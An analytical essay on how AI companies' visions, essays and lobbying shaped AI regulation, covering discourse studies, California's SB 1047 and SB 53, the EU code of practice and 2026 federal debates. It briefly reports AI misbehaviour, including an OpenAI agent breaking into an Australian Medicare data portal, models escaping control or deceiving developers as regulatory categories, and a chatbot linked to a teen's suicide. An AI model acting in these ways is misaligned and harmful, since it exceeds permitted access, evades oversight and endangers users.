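The people who brought neglected risks back to regulators' attention mostly had no stake in promoting the technology. The NTSB investigates accidents and does not have to encourage an industry, while a reinsurer loses money if it ignores a hazard. A government worried that company visions narrow the risks its regulators consider might achieve more by protecting such bodies than by trying to tone down company speeches. But these bodies often acted late. The NTSB issued its findings on Uber after Herzberg's death, and a risk that first appears as a very large disaster would leave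 no time for such a correction.

### Limits of the comparison

These three technologies are famous partly because people made extravagant claims about them. Suppose officials overlook an important risk in 30% of new technologies, whether or not anyone hypes them. Of 50 hyped technologies, 15 would have an overlooked risk. A researcher could write 15 convincing histories in which hype led officials to miss a risk, even though hype had made no difference.

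The three histories lack a comparison group of technologies promoted without a grand vision. Fires from e-bike and scooter batteries killed 18 people in New York City in 2023, the year its first law on the safety of those batteries took effect. Few people had promised that e-bikes would transform civilisation, so officials can evidently miss a risk even without such a vision. The contrast between British and American law on driverless cars can show that institutions matter, but it can't show what either country would have done without the vision, because both had heard the same promises.

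Hindsight also distorts the histories, because it is now easy to see that Level 2 cars and blocked fire engines deserved attention in 2017. Officials at the time also heard about hackers taking over whole fleets, mass unemployment among lorry drivers, and cars that would have to choose whom to kill. None of these has yet mattered as much as people feared, but a historian writing in 2040 might identify a different omission.

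For a fairer test, researchers would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. One researcher could take every technology covered in a parliamentary research office's briefings from, say, 2005, and rate how strongly people were promoting each one at the time. Others, who had not seen those ratings, could then compare the risks in the briefings with the harms that followed.

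## What company and government texts about AI say

Historians can't yet study AI with the hindsight they have on nanotechnology, but researchers have compared some of the many texts that companies and governments have published about AI's future. Most of these researchers use discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text defines its subject, whom it treats as responsible and what it leaves out. The method is good at finding omissions, and it can also find wording that companies and officials share, which is a first step towards showing that officials adopted companies' ideas.

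### Four moves in two essays

In "The Intelligence Age", a short essay published on 23 September 2024, Sam Altman promises abilities within a couple of decades that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents" (opening reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation, *The Intelligence Age*). He also says superintelligence could be just "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from publication would be December 2032. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it could do 50 to 100 years of biological research in five to ten years.

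In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compares the two essays and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, but goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalisation.** The writer makes AI seem like the next stage of history, not the result of anyone's decisions. Altman runs from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to the Intelligence Age.
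- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The writer admits a problem without changing the forecast. Altman accepts that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that people need AI developers to reach, without presenting those developers as businesses. In both essays "we" can mean humanity or the company.

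Altman and Amodei run rival firms and have good reason to sound different. Barkett therefore thinks they sound similar at least partly because of the position their companies are in, and not just because of their personalities or public relations.

### Checking the moves against the essays

Self-exemption fits Amodei well, although Barkett quotes him as writing "quasi-religious" where the essay has "essentially religious terms". It fits Altman poorly, because the example from his essay, that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", admits risk without disowning anything.

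Barkett also calls that sentence Altman's single concession to risk, but heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports two more warnings from him. If AI stays scarce, countries may fight wars over it, and it may become a tool for the rich. Altman proposes cheaper and more plentiful computing power as the remedy for both. These warnings illustrate the third move better than the lamplighter does, because Altman uses the dangers as a reason to build faster.

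The claim about indispensability is overstated. Barkett writes that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics behind AI, but Amodei says that "powerful market forces" drive its development. Amodei also worries about "talking your book", investors' slang for promoting what you own, and thinks it is dangerous to view companies as shaping the world on their own. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, one of them well into it, but the essay names the company twice in the first few paragraphs.

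The second move probably matters most to a regulator. Amodei writes that AI's basic development seems inevitable unless the risks derail everything, but that "the risks are not predetermined". An official who accepted both statements would treat safety as a question for policy but see little point in planning to change the pace of development. Amodei bases the first statement on market pressure, so readers can dispute his reasoning.

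He also acknowledges two of the essay's omissions. It describes a world in which "everything goes right", and although he accepts that powerful AI could take much longer to arrive, he sets that possibility aside. An official who read the essay could easily take these other futures into account, but one who saw only a briefing note listing its forecasts would not know they had been left out.

Barkett acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressure could explain some of the similarity, and that the study has no comparison case. It needs one because all four moves might well appear in a hopeful essay about curing disease by a retired biologist with no shares in an AI company. If they did, the companies' position would not explain them.

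Two optimistic essays from one autumn also don't represent everything AI companies publish. Amodei wrote his 2026 essay on AI's dangers to jar people, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In other documents, such as comments on the US AI Action Plan and OpenAI's 2026 paper on industrial policy, companies ask governments for particular measures.

### What "hedging" means

Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025), in *Strategising imaginaries*, analysed documents from 2017 to 2023 by companies headquartered in China, Germany and the United States. They found that the companies relied heavily on what the researchers call "hedging" visions, such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good", and spread these phrases through their publications and their contacts with other organisations. In the researchers' view, this helped the companies handle political differences between countries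 and cope with regulatory pressure in ways that suited them.

"Hedging" here seems closer to an investor's hedging against risk than to cautious writing. A company that sells in all three countries doesn't know which rules it will face. It could present "responsible AI" as data protection in Germany and as social stability in China. Like "membrane technology", the phrase is usefully vague, and it would commit the company to very little in either country.

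Phrases such as "responsible AI" are so vague that they rule out almost no possible future. They might still narrow the choice of remedies, because a regulator who adopts "responsible AI" as a goal may look first to the company's own conduct. The documents can't show whether regulators did this. They also can't show whether a company chose its words sincerely or strategically, since a sincere company could have published the same text.

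### National strategies and the AI race

Governments were calling AI unstoppable years before the 2024 essays. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany that predate ChatGPT. *The Stories We Govern By* summarises their findings that all four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive, the latest step in a long history of technical progress, and in need of political leadership, but that their cultural, political and economic aims differed. An article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, likewise reports that countries shared the ambition to lead in research and business, but that France called its strategy "AI for humanity".

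Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such strategies create a "lock-in", because investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled. Van Lente described much the same process for membranes. Strategy documents can show that a promise was made, but evidence that it constrained anyone's decisions could come only from later budgets.

These dates rule out Altman's and Amodei's essays as the source of the idea that AI is inevitable, though not earlier company influence. However, the idea is older than any of today's AI developers. *The Stories We Govern By* traces it to 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems.

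Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* traces talk of an AI race back to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and American commentators began writing about an AI cold war. But the Chinese plan didn't mention the United States, and Canada had published its own plan for global leadership in March 2017.

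In Boine's reading, a 2021 report by a US national commission on AI is full of Cold War parallels. Congress had set up the commission, but its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so a researcher comparing company language with government language would have trouble classifying the report.

Boine argues that the Cold War story contributed substantially to what followed, including $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking. But the commission also had a practical reason to recommend such spending, since one company in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, made most of the advanced chips.

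### The Commission beside Google and Microsoft

The most useful of these comparisons, Evers's *Talking Past Each Other?*, distinguishes between using the same words and meaning the same things. It examines what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about "ethical AI" between 2017 and June 2023. All three used much the same vocabulary while ethics was voluntary, but they began to disagree openly after the Commission announced in 2020 that it intended to legislate.

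| Subject | While ethics was voluntary | Once binding law was in prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | The Commission saw guidelines as a step towards law; the companies thought guidelines were enough | The Commission wanted detailed rules covering every sector; the companies wanted performance targets, set sector by sector |
| Transparency | All three supported it, but only the Commission gave much detail | The Commission proposed giving authorities access to training data and source code; the companies objected, citing privacy, security and trade secrets |
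| Fairness | All three mainly meant removing bias by technical means | The Commission proposed that data sets be "free of errors and complete"; Google said this was not technically feasible |

The documents up to 2019 seem to show a consensus. Evers suggests that much of it came from vague wording, since nobody could tell whether Google and Microsoft agreed with the Commission's detailed idea of transparency until a law forced them to state their positions.

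The Commission and the companies did agree that rules should be stricter where AI poses more risk. The Commission adopted this approach in its 2020 white paper, and the companies endorsed it in their replies. Evers therefore thinks the Commission may have influenced the companies.

The view of fairness in European texts on AI narrowed slightly between 2019 and 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines listed unfair competition and price-fixing among the harms AI could cause, along with prejudice and discrimination. The 2021 proposal treated fairness almost entirely as a matter of biased data, though competition law already covered price-fixing. Microsoft objected that a system's design and its testing in use were equally important. It had its own reasons for objecting, since it preferred targets to rules about data.

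Evers chose and sorted the passages alone, and the study covers two companies and the first draft of the AI Act. Evers acknowledges the study can't show that the prospect of legislation caused the disagreement. Companies may have become more specific because ChatGPT and its rivals had made the questions more pressing, although the first replies came well before ChatGPT.

### Did Brussels copy Silicon Valley?

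A later study, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026), makes the stronger accusation that the EU reproduces Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones with technical fixes. It examined the 2019 ethics guidelines, the 2024 AI Act and the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. It coded each text on eight dimensions, including the future it treats as desirable, the risks it identifies and who it makes responsible.

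Oleart and Flores Moleón found a gradual shift between the 2019 guidelines and the 2025 code of practice. The expert group behind the guidelines wanted public participation, paid attention to society and the environment, and warned that a code could never replace ethical reasoning. The 2025 code of practice deals with risk mainly through documents. Companies write a safety framework, evaluate their models and report the results. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that this turns political questions about AI's purposes into questions of compliance.

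The study is decent evidence that the official texts changed, but poor evidence that EU officials copied companies, because it coded no company texts. Officials have used the language of risk assessment and record-keeping for decades in rules for chemicals, medicines and software. A model report resembles the paperwork for a new drug at least as much as it resembles an essay by Altman.

Some of the omissions are also smaller than the study suggests. Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, although the study says the Act never acknowledges the environmental impact of AI systems. The study's criticism on labour is stronger, since the Act does not deal with the people who label training data.

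The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of 2025 matches company forecasts most closely. In it, the Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities", the same expectation found in the chief executives' essays. The Commission may have taken it from them, or it may have looked at how fast the models were improving.

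### Rival pictures of AI

Onur Bakiner analysed 302 replies to the draft AI Act and found plenty of disagreement, which suggests that no single company vision dominated the debate. *The Stories We Govern By* reports that respondents differed over what AI is, how far the law can or should steer technology, and whether lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with the lawmakers. The analysis covers only people and organisations that chose to reply, and it can't show how much weight officials gave each reply.

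The final Act seems to have kept some of that variety. Boine argues that it combines several incompatible ideas of what AI is, held by different communities such as AI safety advocates and researchers on algorithmic accountability. This mix may have made the law less coherent, but it is evidence against the idea that the drafters had only one future in mind.

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares three competing views of AI risk, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees regulation as the danger and believes more technology can solve any material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, wants marginalised communities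 to help design technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems. A government following the first text would plan for a halt in development, one following the second would repeal rules, and one following the third would give people ways to refuse harmful systems.

None of these texts comes from a frontier developer, although Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. They show that officials can find competing visions, but not how much OpenAI's vision differs from Anthropic's. Oldenburg and Papyshev picked the three groups because they assess risk differently, so the comparison was bound to find differences. Their claim that each vision treats AI's path as predetermined is also hard to reconcile with their statement that Gebru's institute does not regard AI as inevitable.

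In the doctoral thesis *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) finds a similar pattern in 40 interviews with experts in Germany, the United States and China. Interviewees in all three countries talked about an AI race. Many in Germany and the United States also described AI as a tool under human control, often to counter both hype and predictions of doom. Richter concludes that no group entirely dominates the debate, though the largest technology companies try to "play the whole field" through lobbying, public messaging and their own platforms. Forty interviews is a small sample for three countries, and the Chinese interviewees included no journalists or campaigners.

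Policymakers do not always give rival visions of AI equal attention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their stories about AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. However, two of the hearings covered nearer-term issues, journalism and election deepfakes, and at the last one former insiders criticised the companies. The transcripts of the testimony don't show what senators believed afterwards.

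### What matching words can show

Some words are so common in writing about AI that a match means almost nothing. Evers cites a review by Thilo Hagendorff in which about 80% of ethics guidelines converged on accountability, privacy and fairness. Suppose that each of these words appears in 80% of guidelines and that nobody copies anybody. The chance that two guidelines picked at random both contain "fairness" is then

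0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

If a phrase appears in only 1% of guidelines, two guidelines would both contain it by chance in just one of every 10,000 pairs. An unusual phrase is therefore much better evidence of copying than a common one, and a shared mistake is better still. When several speakers repeat that human error causes 94% of crashes, without the original survey's warning against that interpretation, they probably have a common source.

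Even when copying is clear, it may not be clear who copied whom. Google and Microsoft announced their AI principles in 2018, a year before the EU's guidelines, but the Commission's approach to risk predates those principles. Companies and officials may also have written the shared language together, since the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines included people from industry. Companies may also adopt official language so that policymakers will listen to them. One American expert in the interviews said that policymakers mostly don't understand the language of technology but are comfortable with that of economics. A lobbyist who writes in economic terms for this reason will produce texts that match official ones because officials used those terms first.

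None of these studies tested whether a text changed an official's mind. Barkett treats the two essays as attempts to establish a vision and leaves open whether they succeeded. A minister might use Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a speech because it is a good phrase, while the ministry's budget assumes slow adoption, or might never quote him and still plan for the future he describes.

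## Tracing company positions into AI plans and laws

Matching wording rarely shows who copied whom, but dated documents sometimes do. These include companies' written requests to governments, officials' published plans, and the abandoned versions of bills that legislatures keep. Two American cases have enough of these records to trace. The first runs from companies' comments to the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025. The second follows the definition of "catastrophic risk" from a vetoed California bill to a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026.

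### What Meta asked for and what it got

In February 2025, the US government asked the public what an AI action plan should contain. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student study by Dinesh, compares seven companies' replies with the plan the White House published five months later.

The most specific match concerns wetlands. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires builders to get a permit before putting dredged or fill material into protected waters. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of projects in advance. Dinesh reports that Meta asked for a "Nationwide Permit for Data Center Uses" and a faster section 404 process. Dinesh concludes that officials took parts of the plan directly from comments like Meta's.

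Meta got less than that suggests, because the plan only recommended that the Army Corps of Engineers "explore the need" for such a permit (Arnold & Porter, *Data Centers and Permitting Reform*, 2025). An executive order issued the same day, quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2025), told the Army to review its permits and determine whether a new one was needed.

The White House was more specific, seeking a permit that "does not require a Pre-Construction Notification" and covers sites as large as a modern AI data centre, according to FedScoop. The Army Corps of Engineers learns about projects before work starts through these notifications. If it doesn't know about a data centre, it can't ask how the building would affect nearby wetlands.

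Six of the seven companies wanted faster permits, and OpenAI asked for "categorical exclusions", which spare a class of projects from detailed environmental review. The plan recommended a categorical exclusion for data centres, as Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) describes.

Dinesh argues that these similarities can't be coincidence because agencies must by law consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule. The plan was not a rule, and the comments were replies to a request for information, so officials could legally have ignored them all.

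Popular measures, like common words, also produce matches by chance. Suppose each of the seven companies has a 30% chance of asking for a certain measure, and officials read none of the replies. The chance that at least one company asked for it is still

1 − 0.7^7 ≈ 92%

Meta's permit is better evidence than this, because few people would think of it independently. But the Corps was already renewing its nationwide permits, which were due to expire in March 2026, so lawyers for any large builder had a reason to suggest a new permit.

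Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because none of the other six companies discussed them. This is less convincing, since Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Andreessen's investment firm, both outside Dinesh's sample, made similar arguments in their own replies. In July 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department had also advised against restricting open models.

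### Export controls and the deleted risks

Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls than the Biden administration's. The plan instead recommended stricter enforcement, which Dinesh takes as a sign that industry influence has limits.

Google and OpenAI were only partly defeated. They objected mainly to the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two months before the plan came out, that it would rescind that rule. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, so whatever the government decided would have matched some developer's comment.

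The plan's clearest removal of risks is its recommendation to delete misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal agency's guidelines on AI, which Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* reports. The guidelines are a risk management framework that many organisations use as a checklist. Dinesh doesn't report any company asking for the deletions, and they fit what Trump had campaigned on, so officials' existing aims explain them better than company visions do.

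### How catastrophe acquired a number

At a summit at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, but did not specify how many deaths would count as catastrophic.

The British government had focused the summit on misuse and loss of control, leaving problems such as bias and job losses mostly to other forums. More than 100 campaign groups, unions and individuals complained in an open letter that this shut out the people AI was already affecting.

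Two months earlier, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models. The policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework that used a similar dollar figure and tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously.

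California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered several of the same dangers but set a far lower threshold for harm. It defined "critical harms" as those causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three campaign groups as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

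| Text | Harm required | Who put it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Anthropic |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million | Wiener and three campaign groups |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Two state legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes |
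| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | Wiener and three campaign groups, two of them the same |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | The same; it is unclear who asked for the lower casualty figure |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 people, or $1 billion, and the risk must be imminent | Anthropic, following California |

Campaigners and legislators therefore set the thresholds in state law, while the general idea of AI catastrophe came from a wider circle that included developers. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener said the issue came to him "organically from folks in the AI space in San Francisco", including start-up founders and engineers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised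 by the Center for AI Safety. Because these groups are so closely connected, it may be impossible to tell who persuaded whom.

Most of the big developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for major changes in a letter discussed in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, an online review. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them. One commenter objected that liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a developer worth $5 billion that caused $400 billion of damage could pay for only 1.25% of it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

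Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. One of his objections was that it didn't consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. That was an argument for considering more kinds of risk, but Wiener's next bill didn't take it up.

### What California considered and left out

Lawmakers voting on that next bill, SB 53, had a staff analysis that described far more dangers than the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing that September, discusses deepfakes, biased or unreliable systems, job losses, market concentration and environmental damage. It also cites Altman's "few thousand days" forecast and Amodei's shorter one, and notes that some experts are doubtful.

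An official document cites a chief executive's essay as a source on timing, which is good evidence that officials took up the essay's claims. But the document also presents the doubters and a long list of ordinary harms, so the citation is poor evidence that the essay displaced other views or risks.

One of SB 53's omissions is hard to justify by the size of the potential harm. The committee's staff warned that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few models, a single flaw could affect them all. If such a flaw led hospitals to give the wrong doses and killed 500 people, SB 53's definition would probably not cover it, because it would be an ordinary malfunction. The definition covers help with weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, and models that escape control. SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave harms of similar severity, which might have covered this case,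 but SB 53 has no equivalent.

Experts may have contributed to this gap. The governor's working group advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning dangers beyond those people already accept from older technologies. Software failures are familiar, so they rate low by that standard even when they could be very large. Anthropic has since announced one of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its chief global affairs officer, though his later job is very weak evidence about the advice he gave in 2025.

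Wiener said SB 53 was never meant to address every risk, and that other bills dealt with discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams.

Trade associations had a more visible effect. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as of July 2025 and the committee's proposed amendments. By September, the bill's author had cut it back "to address opposition concerns".

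| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted across | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developers must report it | Developers must report it if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Developers must report it if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Developers must report it if it causes death or injury |
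| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The change in which cyberattacks are covered is probably the most important. If a criminal gang used a model to plan an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the July definition would have covered it. The final definition probably wouldn't, because people were directing the attack.

So California's drafts show particular risks being dropped between versions for an officially stated reason, which is evidence that the histories of earlier technologies mostly lacked. But that reason was lobbying for lighter duties, and the analysis does not suggest that the associations persuaded anyone to expect a different future. Over the same period, the bill's casualty threshold also fell from 100 to 50, which made the law broader. That change isn't on the committee's list of concessions.

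Anthropic supported SB 53 and said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. This made the bill easier to pass, and also meant that the law started from the risks companies had already chosen to measure.

### From Sacramento to Congress

Other legislatures copied California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched those in the three states.

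Legislatures could have copied one another's definitions without company influence, because reusing a definition that has already passed saves work and firms would rather comply with one standard than four. Some omissions also didn't last. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement California dropped would have started two years later.

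In June 2026, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. The framework would go beyond California's law by requiring developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and to have outside evaluators. Amodei argued at the time that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

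The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker than many readers of the framework expected. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and passed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

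Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider the figure. He also said that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Cimino was right about where the threshold came from, but California uses it to determine which risks developers must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft bill would use it to determine when the government could stop a model. Even if officials had good evidence that a model would kill 40 people next week, they couldn't use the bill's blocking power, because 40 deaths is below the threshold.

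In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators could certify themselves, and a court would have to weigh how blocking a model might harm its developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored both Californian bills, was one of the angriest critics. Campaigners who had accepted the threshold as a trigger for disclosure objected to how Anthropic's draft used it.

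Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. He also says it was protecting itself after a "capricious" executive branch had targeted it, which would explain the narrow blocking power without reference to the company's vision of the future. Some of the draft's provisions were stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on security and on AI that automates AI research.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, such as risk evaluations and audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Legislators could therefore adopt every requirement and still be unable to measure the danger reliably.

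### Europe's changing list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, uses no casualty threshold. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so changes to its list of systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) are easy to trace.

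The first draft, in November 2024, named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, in March 2025, signatories had to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters treated automated research as a capability that could lead to other risks. They moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

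After campaigners objected, the final code partly reversed this change. It kept the four named risks but also required companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer must now consider discrimination, though it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

Companies had opportunities to press for the change, since developers attended separate workshops with the experts leading the work. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called this privileged access. Another explanation is legal. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is not specific to them because a simple hiring program can also discriminate. The Act covers hiring programs under separate rules.

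OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks in April 2025, but Europe's experts kept harmful manipulation on their mandatory list of risks three months later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by unsupervised models and, mostly, loss of control, while the EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. American and European officials had heard much the same warnings from the same companies, so those warnings alone can't have determined which risks regulators chose.

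### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for AI development to slow down, a much bigger request than a reporting law. Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were also calling for a slower race. These appeals did not succeed, which suggests that governments do not simply adopt company visions as their plans.

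Speaking in Ireland the next day, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium.

The episode is strong evidence that officials don't believe everything developers tell them, but weaker evidence that they ignore company visions altogether. Trump said in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI wins", after several developers had spent years describing AI as a race that America must win. He may have accepted only the part of their story that suited him, or he may have already believed it. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they left America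 ahead of China.

The warning persuaded some people, including Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, who said Amodei had convinced him that development must slow down. This counts against the theory that lobbying only helps politicians who already agree, though Rogers was running in a swing state where many voters were uneasy about AI.

Amodei's essay can't have prompted two other proposals, because both were under way before it appeared. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were already campaigning to ban superintelligence, which went further than the companies wanted. Two days before the essay, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill, and that a researcher's warnings on resigning from Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers. The researcher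 had learned about the danger while working at Anthropic, but was not speaking for the company.

### Incidents and everyday harms

Accidents may have influenced officials more than essays did. Hashim writes that AI safety mattered much less in politics in June 2026 than in October, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control.

In one of those incidents, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". The breach came nowhere near $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Even so, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government was planning tougher rules by November.

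California's late amendments narrowed when developers must report losing control of a model. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a company's computers without injuring anyone, the July 2025 draft would have required a report. Under the law as passed, the developer would have to report the incident only if it met one of the other definitions, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

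Officials may get a company's interpretation along with the news, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but companies can't easily control when an incident happens or how angry a government will be. A study that traced new rules only to essays and lobbying meetings, or that searched news reports for signs of regulatory capture, could miss this limit on companies' influence.

Regulators have also acted on harms unrelated to catastrophe. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot from Character.AI, had campaigned for it. The law requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

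Lawmakers saw danger in something that companies were promoting. The passage about manipulation in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cited Zuckerberg's vision of a future in which most of a person's friends are AI.

The Federal Trade Commission is using even older powers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices without showing that anyone might die, so the companies' definition of catastrophe does not limit its investigations.

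### Did company warnings widen the agenda or set its limits?

There is a fairly good case that developers' warnings widened the range of risks lawmakers consider. Within three years of the Bletchley summit, three American states and the EU had made rules about loss of control, a danger few legislators had discussed before 2023. Wiener says he heard about catastrophic risk from people in the industry. Others raised these dangers too, but developers' warnings carried weight because the developers were criticising their own product.

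People who think the companies also set the agenda's limits can point out that American lawmakers then kept choosing from roughly the same short list of disasters: weapons, cyberattacks and models beyond human control. These are dangers from AI that works extremely well. The hospitals in the earlier example would instead face a future in which AI is unreliable but everyone depends on it. No U.S. law on frontier AI seems to have been written for that future.

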